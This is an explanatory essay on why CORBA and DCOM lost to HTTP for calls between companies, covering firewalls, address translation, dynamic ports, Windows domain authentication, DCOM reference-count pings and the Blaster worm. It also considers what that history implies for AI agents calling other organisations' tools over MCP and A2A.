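# Why CORBA and DCOM lost to HTTP at the firewall, and what that implies for connecting AI systems across organisations

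## What does it take for one company's program to call another's?

A remote procedure call (RPC) is a request that makes a program on another machine run a named operation and return the result. Programmers have used RPCs to divide work between computers since the 1980s. In the 1990s, two competing designs extended the idea. CORBA was a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium of software vendors, and DCOM was a Microsoft design that the company built into Windows and hoped to see on other systems too. Their backers meant them to connect programs over any network, including the internet. Both worked well enough inside a single company but mostly failed between companies, where calls travelled instead over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use to fetch pages.

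AI systems now call programs that other organisations run, so engineers are again choosing protocols for calls between organisations. Whether the failure of CORBA and DCOM is relevant to that choice depends on what such a call involves.

### One call, from a retailer to a supplier

Suppose a retailer's ordering program needs the number of units of item 4471 in a supplier's warehouse, and the supplier runs a program that can look this up. If both were parts of one program on one machine, the programmer would write a single line, `getStockLevel(4471)`, and the answer, say 312, would come back almost at once.

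RPC is meant to keep that line nearly unchanged when the two programs run on different machines. Birrell and Nelson's classic paper, *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984), describes a system they built at Xerox that uses a pair of stand-ins called stubs. The ordering program makes an ordinary local call to the stub on its own machine. That stub packs up the operation's name and arguments, and a communications package sends them over the network while the ordering program waits. A second stub on the far machine unpacks them and makes an ordinary local call to the real stock program, and the result comes back by the same route. Another program generates both stubs from a list of operations and their argument types, so the programmer writes almost no networking code. CORBA and DCOM kept this arrangement but used different names for its parts. The piece on the far machine is a "skeleton"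 in CORBA and a "stub" in DCOM, as Carr explained in *CORBA and DCOM*, a 1997 primer for the trade paper *Web Week*.

Birrell and Nelson worked on a network of about 160 local networks joined by leased telephone and satellite lines. It was all Xerox's, so one company ran both ends of every call. In the stock example, a different company runs each end, and that changes most of the steps.

The calling program must first find the machine it wants to call. Birrell and Nelson used a company-wide directory, with at least three copies of each entry, where a server registered its address and a caller looked it up. They rejected writing the address into the calling program, which would tie it to one computer too early, and broadcasting a request to every machine, which would disturb those with no part in the call. A retailer and a supplier have no such directory in common, but they do share the internet's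 public naming system, which translates a machine's name into a numerical address.

CORBA and DCOM are distributed object protocols, meaning RPC protocols in which the caller holds a reference to a particular object on another machine. An object is a bundle of data together with the operations that work on it. The supplier might have one object per warehouse, and the retailer's program would hold a reference to the Leeds one. The caller uses the reference to locate the object. In the Object Management Group's *The Common Object Request Broker* (1995), the specification of CORBA 2.0, the internet form of a reference holds a host name or address, a port number and an "object key", a run of bytes that only the server interprets. DCOM's references are less direct. In Brown and Kindel's *Distributed Component Object Model Protocol* (1996), a reference carries an identifier that a resolver service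 on the server's machine translates into connection details.

Either way, the server's side supplies the location, and the caller has to be able to use it. Network address translation (NAT), which rewrites addresses at a network's edge and hides the real addresses of the machines inside, can prevent that. The supplier's stock machine may have the address 10.0.0.12, which thousands of other companies also use internally, and the retailer's office can't reach the machine at that address.

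Once the retailer's program has a usable address, it still needs a port, the number that identifies which program on a machine a network connection is for. The supplier's machine might run a mail server, a web server and the stock program at once, each on its own port. By convention, HTTP uses port 80 and encrypted HTTP uses 443. CORBA's internet protocol, IIOP, had no conventional port in the 1995 text, and OMG left each installation to pick an unused one. DCOM assigned most of its ports while the programs were running.

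Ports matter because of the firewall, the device or program that controls which connections may enter or leave a network. Administrators commonly write its rules in terms of addresses and ports. If the supplier's firewall admits connections only on port 80, it blocks a call to the stock program on port 5012, and the ordering program receives an error or no reply. The retailer's own firewall may block the call before it leaves.

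Companies with public websites had already opened port 80, the port HTTP uses. In HTTP, a client connects and sends a request that names a resource and what to do with it, and the server sends back a status code and, usually, some content. The protocol is stateless, meaning that each request carries everything the server needs to answer it. Berners-Lee, Fielding and Frystyk's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol* (1996) defines intermediary programs that act as portals through a firewall, on the client's side or the server's. It also lists "distributed object management systems" among the things people might build on HTTP. It was published in the same month as Microsoft's DCOM protocol.

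When the call reaches the stock program, the supplier has to establish that it really comes from the retailer and then decide whether this retailer may see stock levels. The retailer also needs to check that the answer comes from the supplier and not from an impostor. Within one company, an administrator issues accounts for both machines, and the program can identify a caller by checking the list of accounts. The retailer and the supplier are separated by a trust boundary, the line between systems whose operators do not control, and need not believe, each other. *RPC* (Thurlow, 2009), the internet standard for the RPC protocol that Sun Microsystems developed, lists authentication in both directions as a requirement. But the protocol itself only provides fields for the credentials, up to 400 bytes each, and leaves their meaning to separate schemes. The two companies still have to agree on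 a scheme, and one of the permitted settings is no authentication.

Encoding the arguments is nearly trivial between identical machines, but computers differ in the order in which they store the bytes of a number. One machine stores 4471 as the bytes 00 00 11 77 (in hexadecimal) and another as 77 11 00 00. A program that reads the first in the order of the second will look up item 1,997,602,816. Each protocol therefore fixes a format. Box's *A Young Person's Guide to The Simple Object Access Protocol* noted that the differences between DCOM's format and CORBA's were minor but enough to make them incompatible. Some arguments, such as pointers, cannot be sent at all, because a pointer is an address in the caller's own memory and has no meaning on a machine that does not share that memory.

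Finally, the reply has to reach the caller. IIOP numbers each request so that the caller can match replies to calls even when they arrive out of order. A remote call is slower than a local one. On the Xerox machines a local call took under 10 microseconds, while a bare exchange of packets on the faster of the local networks took at least 120. A worse problem is that the reply may never arrive, and Thurlow warned that the caller cannot then assume that the operation did not run. The retailer's program can safely repeat a stock query, but repeating an order for 312 units might buy 624.

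### CORBA, DCOM, HTTP and SOAP from 1991 to 2006

These steps were no secret in the 1990s, and the companies behind CORBA and DCOM were explicitly planning for the internet. When Microsoft published the DCOM protocol in May 1996, its product manager James Utzschneider described existing component applications as "tiny little islands in a huge sea of Web pages". DCOM was meant to let these applications communicate with each other.

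- 1991: OMG issued CORBA 1.0, in October according to the Object Management Group's *CORBA History*. In the same year Tim Berners-Lee wrote down the original HTTP standard, a copy of which survives in Stanford University's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP)*. The web had used the protocol since 1990.
- July 1995: OMG dated the first text of CORBA 2.0, which added IIOP.
- May 1996: Microsoft published the DCOM protocol, previously "Network OLE", and Berners-Lee and colleagues published the specification of HTTP/1.0.
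- July to September 1996: Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 on 31 July 1996. On 18 September Microsoft offered a test version of DCOM for Windows 95, noted that NT 4.0 already included DCOM, and described it as "COM with a longer wire", COM being its existing system for connecting components on one machine.
- September to November 1999: Box, Kakivaya and colleagues published *SOAP* (1999), the first draft of a protocol that sends remote calls as XML text inside ordinary HTTP requests. On 29 November Microsoft released version 1.0.
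- May 2000: the web standards body W3C published Box, Ehnebuske and colleagues' *Simple Object Access Protocol (SOAP) 1.1* (2000), with IBM and Lotus now among the contributors' employers.
- July 2002: OMG released CORBA 3.0.
- June 2006: Henning published *The Rise and Fall of CORBA*. Henning had sat on OMG's architecture board, and by then found CORBA mostly connecting components inside companies' own networks, behind the firewall, with some growth in real-time and embedded systems.

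Sources date CORBA 2.0 anywhere from 1995 to 1997. The specification's title page reads "Revision 2.0, July 1995, Updated July 1996". The Object Management Group's own history gives August 1996, the catalogue page for its *CORBA* (2000) gives an adoption date of February 1997, and Henning gives 1997. The later dates probably mark the revised text and its formal adoption. The pages that define IIOP are dated July 1995, so that is the date to use for the protocol.

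The difference matters because the early date puts CORBA's internet protocol on paper before Microsoft published DCOM's, and the late one puts it after DCOM had shipped. Version 2.0 was also the first to make calls between companies plausible. CORBA 1.0 standardised how a programmer writes a call but not the messages that cross the network, so two vendors' products had no common way to communicate. *Lecture 04*, a set of University of Colorado course notes, describes OMG as adding a standard protocol "grudgingly" after that failure. Products lagged behind the specification, and in March 1997 Carr still listed the industry's failure to agree on interoperability among the reasons CORBA had not gained wide commercial acceptance.

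### The same call, made by an AI system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and takes actions, often by calling tools. AI applications use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, to connect to outside tools and data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through MCP. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents use to discover each other and delegate tasks.

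If an AI agent replaces the retailer's ordering program and the supplier offers `getStockLevel` through an MCP server, the agent's software still has to find the supplier's machine, reach a port that two firewalls leave open, present proof of whose agent it is, encode the item number and match the reply to the request. As in 1996, no administrator runs both ends. MCP and A2A therefore have to handle the same steps, and they also use HTTP for calls between organisations.

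In the 1990s, a programmer decided in advance that the ordering program would call `getStockLevel` and wrote that call into the code. Now an AI agent's model chooses the operation while the agent is running, based partly on a description the supplier wrote, and then reads the answer as text. CORBA and DCOM have no equivalent, and a comparison with them is most likely to fail here.

This leaves the questions of why CORBA and DCOM lost to HTTP between organisations, and which of those reasons hold for AI systems. The usual explanation is the firewall, and it has good support. Chappell, in *Simple Object Access Protocol (SOAP)* (1999), introduced the new protocol as a way for applications to communicate "without being unintentionally blocked by firewalls". Henning, though, thought CORBA's complexity and OMG's committee process did more of the damage, and Box also complained that both CORBA and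 DCOM needed a closely administered environment. If firewalls were the deciding factor, engineers who build on HTTP have already dealt with the problem. If the lack of a common administrator mattered more, then getting through the firewall is the easy part, and the supplier still has to work out whose agent is calling and what to let it do.

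## Why could DCOM and CORBA calls not get through firewalls?

Administrators usually set a company's firewall to refuse every connection that no rule permits, a policy called default deny. So before the retailer's ordering program can call the supplier's stock program, somebody at the supplier has to write a rule allowing connections to the stock program's port. With DCOM, nobody knew which port that was until the stock program had started.

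### Two connections for one DCOM call

Every machine that ran DCOM had a Service Control Manager, a service that found or started objects for remote callers. It always listened on port 135. Other DCOM programs took whatever port Windows gave them, so a first call to the supplier's Leeds warehouse object went through four steps:

1. The retailer's machine connects to port 135 on the supplier's machine and asks for the object.
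2. The supplier's machine starts the stock program if it isn't already running, and Windows assigns the program a free port, say 5012.
3. The reply from port 135 contains an object reference and the details needed to reach the stock program, including its port.
4. The retailer's machine opens a second connection, to port 5012, and sends the call to `getStockLevel`.

*Understanding the DCOM Wire Protocol by Analyzing Network Data Packets* (Eddon and Eddon, 1998) records such an exchange between two machines. The object reference in the reply begins with four bytes that spell MEOW, which make it easy to find in a recording. Next come identifiers for the object and a list of the network addresses where a client can reach the server. Port 135 stays in use after the lookup. The client's machine pings it every 120 seconds, and after three missed pings in a row, the server treats the client as disconnected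 and drops the client's references.

A default-deny firewall at the supplier blocks this call at step 1. If the administrator opens port 135, the call fails at step 4 instead, because port 5012 is closed. Opening 5012 as well would not fix the problem permanently, because the stock program may get a different port the next time it restarts. *Using Distributed COM with Firewalls* (Nelson, 1998) gives the range from which Windows chose the port as 1024 to 65535. To be sure of admitting the call, the administrator would have to open all 64,512 ports, which Nelson called a serious security hole. *DCOM and your Firewall*, a blog post by rmhrisk, gives a smaller range, 1024 to 5000, but rmhrisk also concludes that opening it removes most of the reason for having a firewall.

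Because Windows assigned the ports, programmers didn't have to pick them, and administrators didn't have to resolve conflicts between programs that had picked the same one. Windows assigned only one port per process for TCP, the internet's protocol for two-way connections, so a stock program with 50,000 objects and 2,000 clients needed a single TCP port. Inside one company, where nothing stood between the client and server machines, the port number hardly mattered.

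DCOM preferred UDP between two Windows NT 4.0 machines. UDP sends packets without first setting up a connection, and Nelson thought it very hard to get UDP programs through a firewall without needless risk. Nelson therefore told administrators to put TCP first in the list of protocols. Otherwise, an NT 4.0 client spent 30 to 45 seconds trying UDP before connecting to a server that accepted only TCP.

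### The server's real address inside the reply

Opening every port would still not have been enough if the supplier used NAT. Say the supplier's firewall presents the stock machine, 10.0.0.12, to outsiders as 203.0.113.5. When the retailer's machine connects to 203.0.113.5 on port 135, the firewall changes the destination to 10.0.0.12 and passes the request on. In replies, it changes the sender's address in each packet's header from 10.0.0.12 to 203.0.113.5.

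But DCOM has also written 10.0.0.12 into the body of the reply, as part of the object reference, and the firewall doesn't change the body. The retailer's machine therefore tries to connect to 10.0.0.12, where it can't reach the supplier. The ordering program gets error 0x800706BA, "server unavailable", even though the server answered it a moment earlier.

Microsoft's *DCOM Does Not Work over Network Address Translation-Based Firewall* states that the client must be able to reach the server by its actual address. This limit still applied in Windows Server 2003. Microsoft's *How to configure RPC dynamic port allocation to work with firewalls*, which covers that release and was last reviewed in May 2006, repeats that DCOM cannot work through address translation.

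### The address inside a CORBA reference

A CORBA object reference already held a host and a port, so the client did not need a lookup on a fixed port. IONA Technologies, which sold Orbix, one of the main CORBA products, gives an example in its *Orbix Wonderwall Administrator's Guide* (1999). The reference is in CORBA's standard text form, the letters "IOR:" followed by a few lines of hexadecimal digits. The digits encode, among other things, the host name `ultra.dublin.iona.ie` and the port 2403. A client with this reference connects to that port on that host, and the call fails if a firewall blocks the port.

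In principle, the supplier could give each CORBA program a fixed port and write a firewall rule for it. Abie (2000) wrote in *CORBA Firewall Security* that this worked for simple applications but not for most, because CORBA products generally launched objects on arbitrary ports. A busy machine might also run many CORBA programs, each with its own port, so every new service meant opening another port in the firewall. Henning thought this conflicted with corporate security policies.

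Orbix could behave much like DCOM. If a reference pointed to an object whose server was not yet running, it held the address of a background program, the Orbix daemon. The daemon started the server and replied with a new reference, and the client opened a second connection to the address in that reference.

The problem lasted as long as people ran CORBA software. IBM's *Assigning ORB listener port with firewall instead of dynamically selected* is a support note on the same problem that covers versions of the WebSphere server up to 9.0. In a 2007 thread on Cisco Community, an administrator had already opened the well-known ports but was stuck because the CORBA clients also needed all the higher ones. Another user advised turning off address translation for the server, saying that IIOP did not work with it. A forum thread is weak evidence of how common the problem was, but the problem is what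 one would expect from the protocol's design.

### Calls from the server to the client

Both protocols also let a server call its client, which is known as a callback. Suppose the retailer wants a message when item 4471 falls below 50 units, instead of asking for the stock level every hour. The ordering program creates an object and passes the supplier a reference to it. When stock runs low, the supplier's program calls that object.

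Neither DCOM nor the IIOP of the mid-1990s sent the callback over the connection that the retailer had already opened to the supplier. The supplier's machine opened a new connection to a port on the retailer's machine, and the retailer's firewall blocked it like any other unrequested connection from outside. With DCOM, the supplier's machine might also have to contact port 135 on the retailer's machine first, to find out where the object was. IONA's guide warned that an object inside a client behind a firewall could not receive calls from the server at all. Abie pointed out that Java applets, small programs that a browser downloaded and ran, could not accept incoming connections even without a firewall.

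### Counting the rules

Over HTTP, the retailer's program looks up the address for the supplier's public name, connects to port 80 there and sends one request. The response comes back on the same connection. The path in the request can identify the service, so stock, orders and invoices can all use port 80. NAT does not break the exchange, because the program keeps using the same address and does not need another from the response body.

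The table shows how many permissions are needed when the retailer and the supplier each have a firewall that blocks traffic in both directions by default. The counts assume that both firewalls allow replies on connections they have already permitted, one rule can cover a range of ports, DCOM uses only TCP, there is no NAT, and the supplier has been able to assign fixed ports to CORBA.

| | One service | Three services | Three services and a callback | Ports open at the supplier for three services |
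|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | 2 | 2 | no callback; the client asks again | 1 |
| DCOM | 4 | 4 | 8 | 64,513 |
| CORBA | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

DCOM needs port 135 and its port range open outbound at the retailer's firewall and inbound at the supplier's, which takes four rules. A callback needs the same four in the other direction. CORBA needs one rule at each firewall for every service, plus one at each for the callback.

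These totals are small, and for a single service CORBA needs no more rules than HTTP. But HTTP's two rules usually existed already, because the retailer's staff browsed the web and the supplier had a website. The DCOM and CORBA rules were new, and half of them had to be added to the other company's firewall. A supplier with 200 retail customers could change its own firewall in an afternoon, but it had no control over its customers' firewalls.

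It is less certain how often the client's firewall mattered. Nelson thought firewalls very rarely restricted the ports that inside machines could connect to outside. If Nelson was right, the retailer would not have needed its outbound rules, and plain calls would have needed half as many rules. Abie thought client firewalls normally passed HTTP and blocked other protocols, including IIOP. Practice probably varied a good deal, and a protocol for calls between companies had to work with the strict firewalls.

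### Restricted port ranges

Microsoft's fix was a setting that restricted DCOM to ports the administrator chose. In Microsoft's example, the administrator adds three values to the Windows registry, the system's database of settings, and restarts the server. Every program that takes its port from the RPC system then gets one between 5000 and 5100. Clients need no change because they still learn the port number through port 135. Microsoft advised opening at least 100 ports because several of Windows' own services used the same range.

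Restricting DCOM to ports 5000 to 5100 cut the number of possible ports from 64,512 to about a hundred, but a firewall rule for that range admitted callers to any program using a port in it, whether or not the supplier meant to expose that program. Nelson described a stricter arrangement in which a program got an open port only if it asked for one. This required adding code to each program, so it did not help with software the supplier had bought. Restricting the range also did not solve the problem of NAT. A retailer with a strict firewall still had to open an outbound range for each supplier, and different suppliers might have chosen different ranges.

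Administrators were still complaining about port ranges years later. According to Microsoft's *Allowing Inbound Network Traffic that Uses Dynamic RPC* (2009), before Windows Vista they had to either open large ranges, which exposed the machine, or limit programs to fewer ports than they were designed to use, which might slow them down. From Vista onwards, Windows' built-in firewall tracked the ports that the lookup service on port 135 assigned, and opened each one only to the machine that had asked for it. This fixed the range problem on the server itself, about a decade after DCOM's release. A separate firewall at the edge of the supplier's network needed the same ability before the call could reach the server. The Windows firewall also could not filter RPC traffic by the identifier of the program it was meant for.

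### COM Internet Services

Microsoft also tried using port 80, which was already open. Its COM Internet Services option made DCOM begin each connection with an HTTP-formatted exchange on that port, then send ordinary DCOM traffic over the same connection. *Internet Services*, a book chapter on COM+ (the next version of COM), notes that programmers did not have to change any code.

The server had to run Microsoft's web server with an extra component installed. Administrators also had to add "Tunneling TCP/IP" to the list of DCOM protocols on both the client and the server, then restart them. The retailer could not simply call a supplier that had not made these changes.

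The retailer's web proxy was another obstacle. Many companies sent all their web traffic through a proxy, a program that fetched pages on behalf of the staff. A proxy built to fetch web pages could not handle DCOM messages, so COM Internet Services relied on CONNECT, an HTTP command that tells the proxy to open a connection and pass bytes through unread. O'Reilly's *Proxy Server Configuration* lists the ports for which Microsoft Proxy Server allowed CONNECT by default, which were 443 for encrypted web pages and 563 for encrypted newsgroups. COM Internet Services used port 80, so it could not get through Microsoft's proxy until the retailer's administrator edited the registry on the proxy server.

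RPC over HTTP also did not combine well with the other repair, restricting DCOM to a range of ports. Microsoft's *How to configure "RPC over HTTP" for DCOM communication in Windows 2003* warns administrators not to apply a restricted port range to the new protocol, filter TCP ports on the server, or install the service on a machine that runs Microsoft Proxy Server. One of its steps sets a registry value named `AllowAnonymous` to 1.

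Some developers looked for a way around this. After Service Pack 2 for Windows XP tightened the default settings, one complained on CodeProject that ordinary DCOM could cross the internet only through a virtual private network (VPN), which joins distant machines as if they were on one local network. With a VPN, the retailer and the supplier have to connect their networks before one program can request a number from the other. The developer's alternative was custom code that replaced DCOM's normal transport and carried its calls through a single server port of the developer's choice and the client's proxy.

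### Wonderwall

For CORBA, IONA sold a program called Wonderwall that could interpret the protocol. It ran on the machine between the supplier's network and the internet, and received all CORBA calls from outside on a single port.

Since a reference contains a host and port, the supplier had to give outsiders an altered one. IONA included a tool that replaced the stock machine's host and port with Wonderwall's and kept the object key. The retailer's program connected to Wonderwall as if the object were there. Wonderwall read the object key in the request, looked it up in its own list, connected to the stock machine and passed the request on. This dealt with unpredictable ports and hidden internal addresses, at least for calls into the supplier's network.

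Wonderwall also gave the supplier finer control than any port rule could. It blocked every request that its configuration did not allow, and it could filter by object, operation or the caller's address. An administrator could permit `getStockLevel` on the Leeds warehouse and refuse everything else.

Wonderwall had gaps, which IONA acknowledged in its guide. It could check a request's header but not its arguments, because reading those requires each object's interface definition. It did not filter replies. If an operation returned a reference to a newly created object, the reference contained an internal address, so the administrator had to mark the operation and have Wonderwall rewrite the reference on its way out. A single entry could admit all the objects on a server only for IONA's own products. Wonderwall could inspect encrypted messages only after a separate program had decrypted them.

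Callbacks still failed under the standard protocol, IIOP. IONA extended IIOP so that the server could send requests back along the client's connection, but the extension needed IONA's software at both ends, which defeated much of the purpose of a vendor-neutral standard.

Wonderwall also ran only on the supplier's side, so a strict firewall at the retailer would still block a connection to its port. IONA and others therefore offered a way to wrap IIOP messages in HTTP and unwrap them at a gateway at the supplier. Abie noted that this added processing at both ends and could not support callbacks.

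### OMG's firewall specifications

Each product solved the problem in its own way, so OMG set out to standardise a solution. Its 1998 proposal became part of CORBA 3, and Siegel, writing on behalf of OMG in *An Overview of CORBA 3*, presented it as one of the main additions. Abie describes how it was meant to work.

An object reference would list the firewalls that a caller had to pass to reach the object, and their types. The specification covered three types. A TCP firewall checks only addresses and ports. A SOCKS firewall is a general-purpose relay, normally on the client's side, that opens connections for programs linked with a special library. A GIOP proxy reads CORBA messages and can filter them, as Wonderwall did. The client's software would first check its own settings for an outbound firewall. If it found one, it would send the request there; otherwise, it would send the request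 to the first firewall listed in the reference.

OMG also recommended fixed ports for IIOP, so that administrators could write one firewall rule for it. But the ports were optional, and the documentation was slow to catch up. After reading the proposal, Kuphal still asked for a standard port in *CORBA 3 Firewall Specification*. OMG's *IANA ports for IIOP need to be documented* records that port 683 had been allocated to IIOP while the standard still stated that no such port existed.

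For callbacks, OMG proposed letting the server reuse the client's connection, much as IONA had done. This worked only when the callback came from the host that the client had called. If the supplier's stock program handed the retailer's reference to a delivery program on another machine, that machine had no connection to reuse. The alternative was for the retailer to install a GIOP proxy at its firewall too.

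Reviewers soon found cases where the scheme did not work. OMG's *Problems with routing and/or traversal of firewalls* reports that references did not have to list every firewall on the server's side, which left some calls without a route. OMG's *Traversal algorithm not sufficient* identifies an unstated assumption that the outermost firewall can reach every address behind it. This assumption can easily fail at companies with several internal networks, each behind its own firewall.

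In 2004 OMG adopted a replacement that was incompatible with the original. OMG's *GIOP version 2.0 issue* (2004) quotes the new text, which aimed "to make it possible to create a functional protocol" between CORBA software and firewalls. That wording strongly suggests OMG accepted that its first attempt had not produced one.

The second attempt drew many objections within weeks. OMG's *Common Object Request Broker Architecture*, a public list of issues, still has 29 unresolved entries, most of them about this text. One reviewer pointed out that it provided no end-to-end security, so someone in the middle could intercept and alter a call. Another asked what a client should do if the server never confirmed that it would use the connection in both directions. The rules for identifying callback objects required a random identifier, which could not work for objects whose references had to survive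 a restart.

Henning wrote that OMG's attempts at security and firewall traversal were abandoned because of technical shortcomings and a lack of interest from firewall vendors. OMG's own issue list supports the first reason. The evidence for the second is thinner, but Abie's survey of products in 2000 is consistent with it. IONA, which made Wonderwall, and Inprise, which made a rival called Gatekeeper, both sold CORBA software. Among the established firewalls in the survey, only NAI's Gauntlet had a proxy that checked IIOP messages. A supplier that wanted to receive CORBA calls from outside could buy Wonderwall, but its customers already had their own firewalls, and few of those had any support for CORBA.

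## Why did DCOM and CORBA need machines that trusted each other?

If the retailer and the supplier opened every port in both firewalls and used no address translation, the retailer's call to `getStockLevel` would reach the stock program, but the program would still have to establish who was calling. DCOM normally relied on Windows accounts for this, and the supplier's machines had no record of the retailer's accounts.

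### Accounts in a Windows domain

A Windows domain is a group of machines that share one list of accounts, which an administrator keeps on a server called a domain controller. In Windows NT 4.0, a DCOM server in a domain checked its caller in four steps:

1. The server sends the client's machine a random number.
2. The client's machine encrypts the number with a key derived from the account's password and returns the result with the account name.
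3. The server passes these to the domain controller, which holds the same key and can check the result.
4. The server looks for the account in its own list of those that may call the program.

The password never crosses the network, and Windows does all of this without any work from the programmer. But the ordering program runs under an account in the retailer's domain. The supplier's domain controller has no key for that account, so the check fails at step 3.

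Administrators had ways around this. The supplier could create a local account with the same name and password as the retailer's, but then both companies had to change the password at the same time. Or the supplier could set its domain to trust the retailer's, so that its machines accepted accounts that the retailer's domain controller had checked. This required the two domain controllers to be able to reach each other, and it made the supplier's security depend partly on how carefully the retailer managed its accounts. The protocol also allowed the client and server to skip authentication, but then the supplier's server would accept calls from anyone.

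Box thought an ordinary home computer, such as an iMac or a cheap PC running Windows 95, was unlikely to manage domain authentication. He argued that both protocols needed one vendor's product at both ends. For DCOM, that meant Windows NT on every machine in practice, although other companies had ported DCOM to other systems. Two CORBA products from different vendors could exchange basic calls over IIOP, but their security and transaction services generally did not work together. A retailer using IONA's product might therefore get a stock level from a supplier using Inprise's but have no common way to prove its identity. Without a shared security service, the call was not private either, because, as Henning notes, CORBA's traffic was unencrypted, so someone on the route could read it or pose as either party.

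Box, who helped design SOAP, wrote this article to promote it and gave no measurements to support the claim that a DCOM or IIOP call between two random computers would seldom succeed. Box did not object to either protocol inside a server farm, where one administration ran a few hundred directly connected machines. Companies commonly used DCOM or CORBA there and HTTP for the clients outside. Henning, who thought SOAP had serious technical shortcomings, described much the same division six years later.

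The retailer and the supplier fall between Box's two cases, the server farm and the home computer. Both companies have competent administrators who could make DCOM or CORBA work for one important partner, but they would have to repeat most of the work for the next one.

### Reference counts and pings

A DCOM server also had to keep track of its clients between calls, so that it knew when it could safely delete an object and free its memory. On a single machine, COM kept a count for each object. Each program added one when it obtained a reference to the object and subtracted one when it had finished. When the count reached zero, the object could be deleted.

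DCOM extended COM's reference counting across the network. According to Brown and Kindel, a client's machine typically waited until every local program had finished with an object before telling the server to lower the count, so one remote reference could stand for many local ones. This reduced network traffic, but a client that crashed would never lower the count, and its objects would stay in the server's memory for good. Pings from clients let the server detect these crashes.

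To limit ping traffic, the designers had each machine send pings on behalf of all its programs. Listing 1,024 references to objects on one server would have taken 16 kilobytes per ping, so the machine grouped them into a numbered set and afterwards sent only the set's number and any changes.

When a DCOM client missed three pings in a row, which took six minutes, the server subtracted that client's references. Under Microsoft's *Timer Events*, part of the current DCOM specification, the server then reclaims any object whose reference count falls to zero.

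The load is easy to work out. If *N* client machines each ping once every 120 seconds, the server receives *N*/120 pings a second:

| Client machines | Pings per second | Pings per day | Timers on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 72,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 833 | 72 million | 100,000 |

The last column assumes one ping set per client and follows from Microsoft's *3.1.2.2 Timers*, which requires the server to run a timer for every ping set. If a ping takes about 100 bytes with its headers, 833 a second use over two fifths of a T1 line, the 1.5-megabit leased line that many companies then used. The server also has to answer each ping.

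A large server could probably have handled that, but the pings did no useful work for the client. If each of the 100,000 clients kept its reference and asked for a stock level once an hour, the server would answer 28 real calls and 833 pings a second, or 30 pings for every call. A client could avoid this by releasing the object after each call, but then had to obtain it again for the next one.

Brown and Kindel let a busy server request fewer pings by doubling the interval several times. Doubling it three times would lengthen it to 16 minutes and cut the 833 pings to 104, but the server would then keep a crashed client's objects for 48 minutes. Clients could ignore the request. The current specification doesn't allow the longer interval, since Microsoft's *3.2.2 Timers* caps the client's interval at two minutes.

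The scheme also depended on clients behaving well. A client could obtain thousands of references and keep pinging to occupy the server's memory indefinitely. A hostile program could also subtract references that belonged to other clients, and the server would then delete an object still in use. Brown and Kindel foresaw this second attack and offered "private" references, which the server recorded under each client's identity. Every client had to make an extra, authenticated call to get its own, which brought back the problem of the missing account when the client and server belonged to different companies.

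CORBA had no equivalent of DCOM's pings, so it avoided that load. But when a client released a CORBA reference, nothing changed on the server, which had no standard way to find out that the client had finished. CORBA's designers left programmers to solve that problem.

### Failures that need an administrator

If a DCOM server heard nothing from a client for six minutes, it responded the same way whether the client had crashed or the network link had broken, because it could not tell which had happened. In *A Note on Distributed Computing*, Waldo, Wyant and two colleagues at Sun Microsystems (1994) centred their case against the whole approach of distributed objects on this problem. They named CORBA as the most recent example of a design in which programmers write the same code for local and remote calls.

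Waldo and colleagues found that making remote calls look like local ones conceals four differences. A remote call took between 10,000 and 100,000 times as long as a local one. Pointers lose their meaning on another machine. Calls arrive from several clients at once, in an order that no single system controls. And one part of a distributed program can fail while the rest keeps running, with no common operating system to report which part failed. Waldo and colleagues accepted that faster hardware might someday hide the difference in speed, and that a restrictive programming language might hide the problem with pointers, but they did not think anything could hide the other two differences.

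They illustrated the last with a queue of jobs. A program adds jobs over the network and retries whenever a request times out, so some jobs run two, three or four times, like the retailer's repeated order. Improving the queue's code would not help, because the queue still could not tell a repeated request from a new one. The interface needs to include a number identifying each request, and the programmer can't add one if a standards body has fixed the interface.

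Their evidence from practice was NFS, Sun's own system for using files on another machine. NFS kept the ordinary file operations, such as open, read and write, and carried them over the network. Programs written for local disks had seldom needed to deal with a disk that vanished and came back. If a file server stopped responding, what happened next depended on a setting the administrator chose. With a "soft mount", programs received errors they were not written to handle, and some corrupted their files. With a "hard mount", which almost everyone used, programs froze until the server returned, and one crash could freeze workstations that seemed unrelated to it.

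NFS was tolerable because a system administrator could find and fix a failed server. Waldo and colleagues concluded that its unreliability limited it to fairly small, "centrally administered" groups of machines that were close together. They suggested that a system with a central administrator might not count as truly distributed.

If the retailer's ordering program freezes halfway through a call, the retailer's administrator can't inspect or restart the supplier's machine, and may not know whom to contact.

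This is a good explanation of why distributed objects worked inside companies, but a weaker one of why HTTP did better outside them. Waldo and colleagues called NFS arguably the most successful distributed application yet, so hiding the network had not stopped people from using it. NFS was also stateless, like HTTP, but its failures still troubled users. An HTTP request can time out after the server has acted on it, just as a CORBA call can. HTTP's advantage was that clients could safely repeat its most common operation, fetching a page.

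### Desktop programs and the Blaster worm

If the supplier opened every port, outsiders could reach much more than the stock program. In the June issue of *Crypto-Gram*, a computer security newsletter, Schneier (2000) reported that 48 programs on his own Windows machine used DCOM, including Microsoft PowerPoint, "logagent", and one identified only by a long number in braces. Windows used DCOM for communication between desktop programs as well as for servers, so a typical machine had dozens of these programs, many of which their programmers had never intended to be servers.

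Schneier granted that all 48 DCOM programs might be correctly refusing calls from outside. But there were many ways to misconfigure a DCOM program, and one of the 48 might have let any caller overwrite files. He thought firewalls were right to block DCOM from untrusted sources, and criticised SOAP for bypassing them.

Three years later, on 16 July 2003, Microsoft (2003) published a patch for a flaw in the Windows service that handles requests to start DCOM objects. The service did not check incoming messages properly, so a malformed one could make it run the sender's code with complete control of the machine. The service was on by default in Windows NT 4.0, 2000, XP and Server 2003. The sender needed a connection but no account, so the domain check gave no protection.

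The Blaster worm appeared 26 days later. CERT/CC (2003), the security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, issued an advisory on 11 August. The worm connected to port 135, used the flaw to take over the machine, and made it download and run `msblast.exe` from the attacking computer. The new copy then began scanning for further victims. In laboratory tests, the worm could also flood windowsupdate.com, where Windows users got their patches. CERT/CC passed on reports that some infected machines could not stay connected long enough to download the patch. Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003), also published on 11 August, reported that the worm could spread without anyone opening an email or visiting a website.

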